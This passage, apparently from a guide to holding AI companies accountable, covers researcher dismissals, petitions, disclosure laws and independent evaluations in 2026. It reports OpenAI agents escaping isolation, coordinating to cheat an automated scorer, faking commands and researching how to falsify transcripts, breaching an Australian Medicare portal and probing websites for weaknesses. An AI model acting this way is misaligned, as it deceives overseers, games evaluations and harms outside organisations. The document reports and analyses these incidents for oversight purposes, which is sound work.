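A more specific explanation came out later that month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) adds that the three had been fighting to let outsiders look at the company's systems.

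The use of disappearing messages alone doesn't show that anyone shared a secret. Many people use them for everything, and Redwood Research was one of the two groups OpenAI had invited to investigate the attack. The setting does explain how OpenAI could have lost trust in the three without being able to name a leaked document, since the relevant messages may no longer exist. OpenAI may also have had a legal concern, because it had just received California's subpoena and a company under investigation generally has to preserve relevant records. This is only a guess, as OpenAI has not given that reason publicly.

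Employees who delete messages remove the evidence that would clear them, and the deletion looks bad even when the messages were innocent. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator should use a company-approved channel and get a manager's written agreement about which subjects they may discuss.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent Altman eleven sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. A letter from individual members of Congress doesn't oblige a company to answer.

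OpenAI has not said which information the three mishandled or which written rule they broke. It is also unclear whether they agreed to the phone checks, and whether OpenAI checked the phones of other staff who had worked with Redwood Research.

### How to judge a claim of retaliation

An outsider usually has to judge a claim of retaliation from indirect evidence. Five questions help:

1. What happened, and in what order?
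2. What rule was in force at the time?
3. How did the company treat other staff who did the same thing?
4. What evidence has each side released?
5. What else could explain the dismissal?

People tend to put too much weight on the order of events. A dismissal a week after someone's only complaint in five years is suspicious, but safety researchers raise concerns so often that almost any dismissal of one will come soon after a concern. It is more useful to know whether the company's investigation began before or after the person annoyed somebody senior. OpenAI has not published the date its investigation began. The leak to The Information on 1 September gives it an innocent reason to have started investigating around then. The promises about evaluators make the dismissals embarrassing but don't show a motive.

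The rule matters because a company can tighten its policies and then apply the new version to old conduct. Korbak and colleagues say roughly this happened to them. They say the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was writing policies for it "in real time". OpenAI says the policies were clear. It could largely settle the dispute by releasing the relevant paragraph and the date staff received it, neither of which would reveal anything about its models.

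How the company treated comparable staff is often the strongest evidence, and the hardest for outsiders to get. Suppose that 20 employees used disappearing messages with outside researchers, that five of the 20 were known critics, and that the company dismissed three people, all of them critics. If it had picked the three without regard to their opinions, the chance of that result would be

5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18 ≈ 0.9%

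These numbers are invented, and even a real result like this would need careful interpretation, because the critics might have shared more than the others did. But it would be much better evidence than timing. It would also help to know how the company treated people who complained without talking to outsiders. Casar and his colleagues, citing the New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If those two employees kept their jobs and their prospects, that would support the research leader's statement in an internal memo, quoted by Huo, that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

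The researchers have been more forthcoming with evidence than OpenAI. They signed a detailed account that OpenAI could contradict if it were false, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with specific concerns. OpenAI has offered only general statements. It has reasons to hold back, because employers rarely discuss dismissals in detail and describing a leaked secret would leak it again. Neither reason prevents it from giving the three researchers a written explanation in private.

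The usual alternative explanations are misconduct, poor work and redundancy. Korbak or Balesni may have broken a rule about handling information, and OpenAI may still have been harsher than with a less outspoken engineer. On the public evidence, this combination seems at least as likely as either side's version, though the case for it depends heavily on what OpenAI has declined to explain. Wang's dismissal is the hardest to understand. If her account of the email is complete, OpenAI dismissed her for a mistake she reported immediately, and other staff will be slower to report theirs.

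### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team (a group studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people), lost his job in April 2024 in a similar dispute. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its models. He said that he sent the memo to board members after a security incident, and that the personnel department gave him a formal warning.

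OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking. He said the leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said this was normal practice at the time and that he had removed a sensitive detail first. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI has disputed many of his claims and denied that the concerns he took to the board led to his departure.

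The order of events favours Aschenbrenner, because the warning for contacting the board came before the dismissal. He also says OpenAI told him that the memo was why it was dismissing him rather than warning him again. If he could prove that, it would be close to an admission that the memo contributed. But he was describing a conversation, and OpenAI did not publish the document or its rule on sharing drafts. The Information reported that the company dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time over alleged leaks. An outsider can't use Izmailov as a comparison without knowing whether he had also criticised OpenAI's security. Aschenbrenner's claim is plausible and somewhat stronger than Korbak's on the order of events.

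Aschenbrenner and Balesni both believed they had removed the sensitive parts before sharing something, but in Aschenbrenner's case OpenAI plainly disagreed. Anyone who wants to share a document with outsiders should first ask someone with authority to approve the edited version in writing, because keeping their job will depend on what the company considers sensitive.

OpenAI dismissed the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026. She led the team that wrote rules for how people may use OpenAI's products. She had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and doubted that the company could keep material about child abuse out of it. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. The stated reason did not involve sharing information.

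Every large employer forbids sex discrimination, so the rule is not in doubt here. The important facts are when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether OpenAI usually dismisses managers over similar findings, and none of these is public. OpenAI later postponed adult mode, which suggests that her objections had some merit. The postponement doesn't show why she lost her job, because a company can have an unrelated reason for dismissing someone whose objections were right. The public evidence is too limited to strongly favour either side.

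### Resigning in public

Resignation avoids a dispute over motives, and people pay attention to someone who has given up a well-paid job. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He complained that his team had struggled to get computing power, though OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had at the time. Eleven days later OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to in 2026. Leike can't take all the credit for the committee, since the scandal over exit agreements had broken in the same fortnight. OpenAI also disbanded his team.

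Leike's criticism was useful because others could check it. For example, reporters could ask how much computing power his team had received. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards research team in February 2026, he wrote in a letter that the world was in peril and that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. The letter attracted a lot of attention but gave regulators nothing specific to investigate.

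Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly about the direction of AI development. According to Huo, the attack on Hugging Face contributed to his decision, and his resignation drew lawmakers' attention. Colleagues supported him, and he repeated the warning in testimony, which CBS News presented as that of an "Anthropic whistleblower". The word "whistleblower" fits loosely, because agents of OpenAI, a rival, carried out the attack that influenced him. From his inside knowledge of Anthropic, he could tell legislators little about what went wrong at OpenAI. His warning is better understood as an expert's opinion about the whole industry. It deserves attention for that reason, but it can't replace evidence from inside OpenAI.

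A person who resigns also loses access to new information. Saunders could tell the Senate in 2024 what he had seen at OpenAI, but not what the company did after he left. If the most worried people leave, the company may become less careful. Staying makes sense for someone who can still block a bad release or expects to see important evidence soon, but resigning makes more sense if their objections no longer change anything.

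### Petitions on pacing and military work

Signing a joint letter is safer for employees than protesting alone, because dismissing hundreds of people is expensive and looks bad. It also shows outsiders that many employees share the concern. Joint letters do not guarantee results, as recent petitions show.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, called for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Wang had coined the term "pacing". According to Huo, over a thousand staff of top AI companies signed the letter, including 394 at OpenAI, or roughly 6.6% of its staff if it had about 6,000.

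Some of what the signatories wanted happened. Executives at several companies called publicly for ways to slow down, and by late October, according to Constantin's account of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. But the company was also dealing with runaway agents, a state investigation and angry members of Congress, any of which might have led to a pause without a petition. Koch and his co-authors point out that in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its own technical paper describes as harder to monitor, two days after its chief scientist said he wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable models. The petition probably made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down, but there is little evidence that it stopped a particular model.

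Google's staff have a clearer record of success and failure. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the US military use AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In April 2026 more than 600 staff asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Almost immediately, The Information reported that Google had signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose".

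The difference in numbers is part of the explanation. In 2018 Google had about 85,000 employees, so around 4.7% of them signed. By 2026 its parent, Alphabet, had about 190,000, so the 600 who signed were 0.3% of its staff. But a larger share does not guarantee success. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, some 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but the company did not end them.

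By 2026, Google also had more money to lose by agreeing to its employees' demands. The first Maven contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million, although Google executives hoped for much more later. By 2025, the Pentagon was offering individual AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million, and Google's rivals were competing for the same work. Google had dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, so the signatories of 2026 could no longer accuse it of breaking its own published principles.

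Even the victory of 2018 was limited, because other companies took over Google's work on Maven and the military could do as much as before. That result would satisfy an engineer who didn't want to take part personally, but would disappoint one who wanted to prevent the military from using such systems at all.

A petition is also much safer than disrupting the office. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Some of them said they had only watched. US labour law protects joint action over pay and working conditions, even when workers have no union, but it is doubtful how far it covers a protest about a customer.

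### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

People who sign a letter have no obvious next step if the company ignores them, but a union can keep negotiating. Some of DeepMind's London staff began organising through the Communication Workers Union in 2025. In May 2026 the union's members there voted by 98% to seek recognition for both it and another union, Unite. Their demands included an end to military uses of DeepMind's AI, an independent ethics body, and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

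Only union members could vote, and people who join a union are likely to support recognition, so the 98% result doesn't show what most of DeepMind's London staff wanted. It also didn't oblige Google to negotiate.

If a British employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body. The committee decides which workers the union would represent and may order a ballot of all of them, including non-members. A union used to need a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the whole group. In a group of 1,000, a vote of 300 to 200 would have failed, because 300 is only 30% of the group. Parliament removed the 40% condition in the Employment Rights Act 2025, so the same vote would now win. This helps a campaign in which most colleagues are busy or indifferent.

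Winning would not force Google to discuss its military contracts with the Pentagon, because the compulsory procedure only requires an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss the contracts, but would have little reason to. A strike over them would also be legally risky, because British law protects strikes about matters such as working conditions and the allocation of work, but not purely political ones.

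The demand for a personal right to refuse projects is more promising because it concerns the work Google can require of an employee, which is much closer to an ordinary employment dispute. Such a right would not stop the company from serving a military customer, since someone else could do the work. But if enough people with the same rare skill refused, the effect could be similar.

### When scarce skills give staff leverage

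AI researchers are expensive and hard to replace, which suggests that they can make companies listen. The best evidence comes from OpenAI in November 2023. After the board removed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days. The threat was strong because nearly all the staff had joined it, they had other jobs to go to, and the company would have been worth very little without them. The investors also wanted Altman back, so the board had almost no allies.

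A safety petition usually has none of these advantages. Its leverage depends much more on who is prepared to leave than on how many sign. Suppose that OpenAI has 6,000 staff, of whom 10% leave in a normal year. If a tenth of the 394 people who signed the pacing letter resigned, the company would lose 39 people, about as many as it would normally lose in three and a half weeks. If those 39 included most of the people who knew how to run its largest training job, executives would notice immediately.

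This puts safety researchers in a difficult position. Their skills are scarce, but a company can dismiss three of them and still ship its next model on schedule. The immediate harm falls mostly on the public, who face a less carefully tested system. Safety researchers have more leverage when the law requires their work for a release, or when customers and regulators would refuse a model without it. They also have more leverage when the engineers who build the models will act with them. Wang seems to have had something like this in mind when she urged OpenAI's remaining staff to "take a stand now", in a post that Forlini quotes.

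Being hard to replace also helps employees less when every likely employer wants the same thing. An engineer who objects to military work at Google gains little by threatening to join a rival that also sells to the Pentagon, but one who objects to a gagging clause can move to a company that doesn't use one. If AI agents take over more of the research, companies will need fewer of the people they now fear losing, so staff who want lasting commitments have reason to ask for them soon.

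Demands are much easier to win when the company gives up little by agreeing. Within a month of the first press reports about DeepMind's lifetime clause, Google was reportedly looking at changing the old contracts, and it would lose almost nothing by doing so. The 600 who opposed classified work were asking Google to give up a large customer, and they had not threatened to do anything if it refused.

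## Checking what a company publishes about its models

Someone with no contacts inside an AI company can still catch it breaking a promise, as long as the promise and the evidence are both public. Most of the work is comparing documents and dates. For a newly released model:

1. List what the company had to publish, keeping legal duties separate from voluntary promises.
2. Find the documents and save dated copies, because companies revise their web pages. The Internet Archive may hold the version that applied on the release date.
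3. Compare the date of the report with the date of the release, then compare the tests and safeguards in the safety framework with those in the system card.
4. Note every redaction and the reason given for it, along with anything that is missing without explanation.
5. Find out who checked the company's claims, what they were able to see, and whether the company could edit their findings.

### What California requires

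California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million a year to publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The company sets its own tests and danger thresholds but must then follow what it wrote, so a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one.

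A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could change a rule on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. Anyone who checked the release before then would be comparing it with the old version, so it is worth checking again after a month.

The company must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A system card counts if it has the required contents. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved no outside evaluators can meet the last requirement by saying so.

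A company does not have to publish a report on a model it keeps to itself, which leaves a large gap. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. SB 53 did not require a public report on that model, though OpenAI's framework had to cover internal use, and the state was entitled to confidential summaries of any risk assessments.

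Companies have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did $1 billion of damage, so it probably qualifies only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and had faked some commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and that the faking was small in scale, but treating the attack as reportable seems the better reading.

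An outsider can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because these reports are exempt from records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish yearly figures, but only anonymised and aggregated ones. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

When a company redacts a published document, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. An unexplained redaction is therefore worth querying. The company must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator may be able to obtain it later.

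Only the attorney general can sue over these duties, for up to $1 million per violation. The smallest company that must publish a framework takes in that much revenue in about 18 hours. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but said in August 2026 that the law should go further, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by holding back its competitors.

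### New York and the European Union

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Safety framework and a report on each released model | Much the same | A training-data summary, and sometimes summaries of safety documents |
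| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |

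New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final amendments in March 2026. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53, partly by defining large developers by revenue. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that the original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act also dropped a requirement for third-party audits.

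The final version of New York's RAISE Act kept the shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Companies will have three days to report an incident after discovering it, compared with 15 days in California. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call this a marked departure from California's law. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules, so the state's requirements may become stricter without another vote.

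The EU demands more from companies, but most of what they report goes to officials. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They also agree to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

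The code asks signatories to publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a missing summary is weak evidence of a breach. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it is worth checking which promises a company has made before accusing it of breaking one. The act still applies to companies that refuse to sign.

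### Voluntary promises

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge in the White House accord of September 2026 "to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording sets no minimum period of access, so two days would satisfy it. A useful pledge would also specify what evaluators may see, how long they have access and who controls publication.

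If a company writes a voluntary promise into its safety framework, California's SB 53 makes it illegal to break that promise. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. A company could therefore be liable for falsely saying that outsiders had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, even if no law required the test. Breaking a promise doesn't necessarily make it a misleading statement, because the company may have meant it at the time.

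An audit is more useful if it records each promise's exact wording, date and source document. "We will give evaluators access" in a blog post and "we will not release a model until an evaluator has tested it" in a safety framework are different commitments.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of the law.

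OpenAI's duty was to comply with its own Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog, could make its case from the published framework and OpenAI's public statements about the model. Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, a "high" rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model might deceive its developer, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put the required safeguards in place before the release.

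OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, it said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in testing, and the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute measures.

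The dispute is partly about whether the framework contained the condition about autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. If he is right, OpenAI would have had to change the framework and publish the change with a justification, rather than just explain itself in a system card.

The other question is whether the model met the condition. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's highest scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. That is a fair reason to doubt the company's conclusion, but the framework's condition may require more than those benchmarks measure. An outsider can't settle this without the internal test results.

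Whether OpenAI's claim of ambiguity helps it under SB 53 depends on the charge. A misleading statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, though a judge might consider good faith when setting the penalty. The Midas Project's stronger charge was therefore that OpenAI skipped a required safeguard. It also seems fair to hold a company to the stricter reading of a rule that it wrote and could have clarified before the release.

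The group could not take OpenAI to court itself. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public decision on the complaint appears to have followed. Still, the complaint led OpenAI to explain its interpretation to the press, which it might not otherwise have done. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law basically lets companies choose their own safety plan.

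The case also shows that OpenAI's system card is good evidence of what the company claimed on the release date, but weaker evidence that the claim was true. The card covers product settings, such as a list of websites the agent may visit, separately from the model's safety training. The distinction matters because users can loosen the settings, so those safeguards may not protect anyone from a determined attacker.

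### What METR found at Anthropic

An outside evaluator can sometimes see results that a system card leaves out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which can hardly count as independent.

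In METR's October assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That is a concern if the next model is more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

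After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have formed too favourable an impression, with no way to correct it.

The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could redact or veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear, but the veto is still a bad term because the public might never hear of a review that a company blocked.

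Anthropic has since given METR much deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing power and staffing. They took no payment. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

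Readers have to take much of that on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

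METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used the same access to check what Anthropic had said about AI automating its research. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, on the basis of expected progress. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the earlier February edition, concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. An evaluator can therefore agree with a company's conclusion but find its argument poor, and a press summary may mention only the agreement.

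### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's invitation after the Hugging Face attack was much more limited. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days on its premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which was to last two days. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and increased the number of agent transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but its original plan would have left out most of the evidence.

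The investigators established that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Knowing this, other companies can check their own tests for impossible tasks.

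OpenAI left some of the most important questions out of scope. It did not ask METR and Redwood to examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned fixes, so they could not say whether OpenAI had responded well. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Nolan records that critics faulted OpenAI at the time for giving METR too little time and access.

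There were also too many transcripts for people to read in full. If each of the 1,300 contained a million tokens (about 750,000 words), reading one at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours, and reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. Many of the transcripts were several times longer. So the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that the agents had lied.

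METR took no payment for this work either, although it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR was right to disclose that, but a non-profit that needs a company's permission, premises and computing power is not as independent as a tax inspector. Anthropic itself says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. One of its chosen evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, which at least needs explaining.

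### Whether to publish conclusions or evidence

To remain accountable while keeping its secrets, Anthropic lets evaluators see the private material and publish their reasoned conclusions. This works if the public trusts the evaluators' judgment.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, thinks this is not enough. In her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators are careful and which are too friendly to companies.

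Her last point is especially strong, because a company that chooses its own evaluator has an incentive to choose a lenient one. Full publication isn't realistic, and Cotra accepts some redactions. But the METR assessment of Anthropic's progress shows how much a company can redact while still letting the evaluator publish a headline figure. A regulator with access to the redacted evidence could check whether that figure was reasonable.

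### What the indexes measure

Two indexes save readers much of the work of comparing companies. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index counts disclosures about how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on judgment. For its December 2025 edition, a panel of experts used public evidence and companies' survey answers to consider 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. The panel graded each area from A to F, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

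| Company | Transparency index, out of 100 | Safety index |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Not graded |
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ (2.67) |
| Google | 41 | C (2.08) |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ (2.31) |
| Meta | 31 | D (1.10) |
| xAI | 14 | D (1.17) |

Google discloses more than OpenAI on the first index but has a lower safety grade on the second. Meta's transparency score is more than twice xAI's, but its safety grade is slightly worse, and a safety difference that small means very little. More strikingly, no company got better than a D for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that is much more capable than people.

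A high score on either index can reflect good documentation rather than safe conduct. The transparency index gives companies the same point for reporting an alarming test result as for reporting a reassuring one, which is sensible for measuring openness but makes the total a poor guide to safety. The safety panel judges quality, but mostly from documents, and a company can publish an impressive framework long before anyone knows whether it will follow it. OpenAI had a detailed framework and a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the Midas Project complained that the company's conduct didn't match them.

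The Future of Life Institute also campaigns against building superintelligence, so readers may want to check its reasoning as well as its grades. The individual indicators are more useful to an auditor than the totals, because the auditor can trace a missing point to a document the company has never published.

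## Obtaining what a company has not disclosed

An AI company may have to hand over a document it has not published if the person asking has the legal power to demand it. Journalists and independent researchers do not have this power. Regulators and people who sue the company do, but they may wait months for an answer and often have to keep it confidential. The table starts with the people who have the least power to compel disclosure.

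| Who | What starts it | What they can demand | Likely delay | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists and independent researchers | A tip, a leak, or traces on the open internet | Nothing from the company; records from some public bodies | Days to months | Usually whatever they find |
| Legislators | Public concern, or a bill | Individual members can only ask; a committee can subpoena documents and witnesses | Weeks for a letter, months for a subpoena | Most hearings; documents only if the committee releases them |
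| State attorneys general | A suspected breach of state law | Documents and answers, before any lawsuit | Weeks or months, longer if the company objects | Little until the state sues |
| Federal agencies | A suspected breach of a law the agency enforces | Documents, and testimony under oath | Months to years | Little unless the agency sues or settles |
| Investors, through securities law | A share offering, or a misleading statement to investors | Facts that matter to investors | Set by the offering's timetable; lawsuits take years | Filings, immediately |
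| Litigants, through discovery | A legal claim | Internal messages, data and sworn testimony | Often more than a year | What the parties file openly, what the judge unseals, and what comes out at trial |

Officials can't easily write a good subpoena about an incident that nobody outside the company has heard of, so they often depend on people without legal power discovering it first, as they did with OpenAI in 2026.

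### OpenAI's runaway agents in 2026

The earliest of the well-known incidents took place on DseWiki, a German wiki about programming. Outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made there in May and June, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). The wiki was public, so the researchers could read the edits without permission, but they did not find them until late August.

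Also in June, agents got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the portal held private information, but the agents did not reach anyone's medical records. Australian officials learned of the breach almost three months later.

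After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September.

Reports differ on how long OpenAI knew about the wiki. The headline of Collins (2026) is *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, while Nolan writes that the company reportedly knew for months.

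| When | What happened | When OpenAI knew | Who revealed it | What OpenAI then said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to June | Agents made over 15,000 edits to a German wiki | Weeks before the public did (Collins) or months before (Nolan) | Outside researchers, in early September | It called the incident "misalignment" |
| June | Agents entered an Australian Medicare portal | Before it told Australia, by its own admission | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, on 23 September | It apologised on 29 September and said it should have told Australia promptly |
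| July | Agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | When Hugging Face told it, days later | Hugging Face | Its agents had "slipped out of control"; a 37-page account followed on 26 August |
| Up to 26 September | OpenAI notified over 100 organisations, including a second Australian government body | During the review that followed the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI, around 1 October | It described "misaligned agent activity" |

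It matters a lot whether OpenAI knew about the wiki weeks or months before the story broke in early September. If it knew two months before, it knew by early July, about when the attack on Hugging Face began, and would have had a warning that its agents were getting out. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" such signs in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring a warning is much worse than missing one, and the state's wording suggests it doesn't yet know which happened. Dated internal messages would probably settle this, but OpenAI is unlikely to publish them voluntarily.

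The number of incidents is also uncertain. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing and has sent more than 100 notices, but neither figure counts every incident. The number of notices can differ from the number of incidents because one escape may affect several organisations or none outside the company. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Transluce, a research group, found OpenAI's agents probing data providers' websites for weaknesses during routine tasks. Such tasks may not count as testing, so an official who asks for "testing incidents" could get a truthful answer that leaves these out. A good demand therefore defines "incident" broadly.

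OpenAI had some reason not to announce everything at once, because a company that finds a weakness in someone else's website should normally tell the owner first and allow time to fix it. That does not justify the nearly three months that passed before Australia's government found out. Koch et al. quote Sam Altman's explanation, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." They also cite a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents. Individual members could do little about that except complain publicly. California's deadlines for reporting incidents may not have helped either, since they cover only a narrow class of events.

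### California's subpoena and lawsuit

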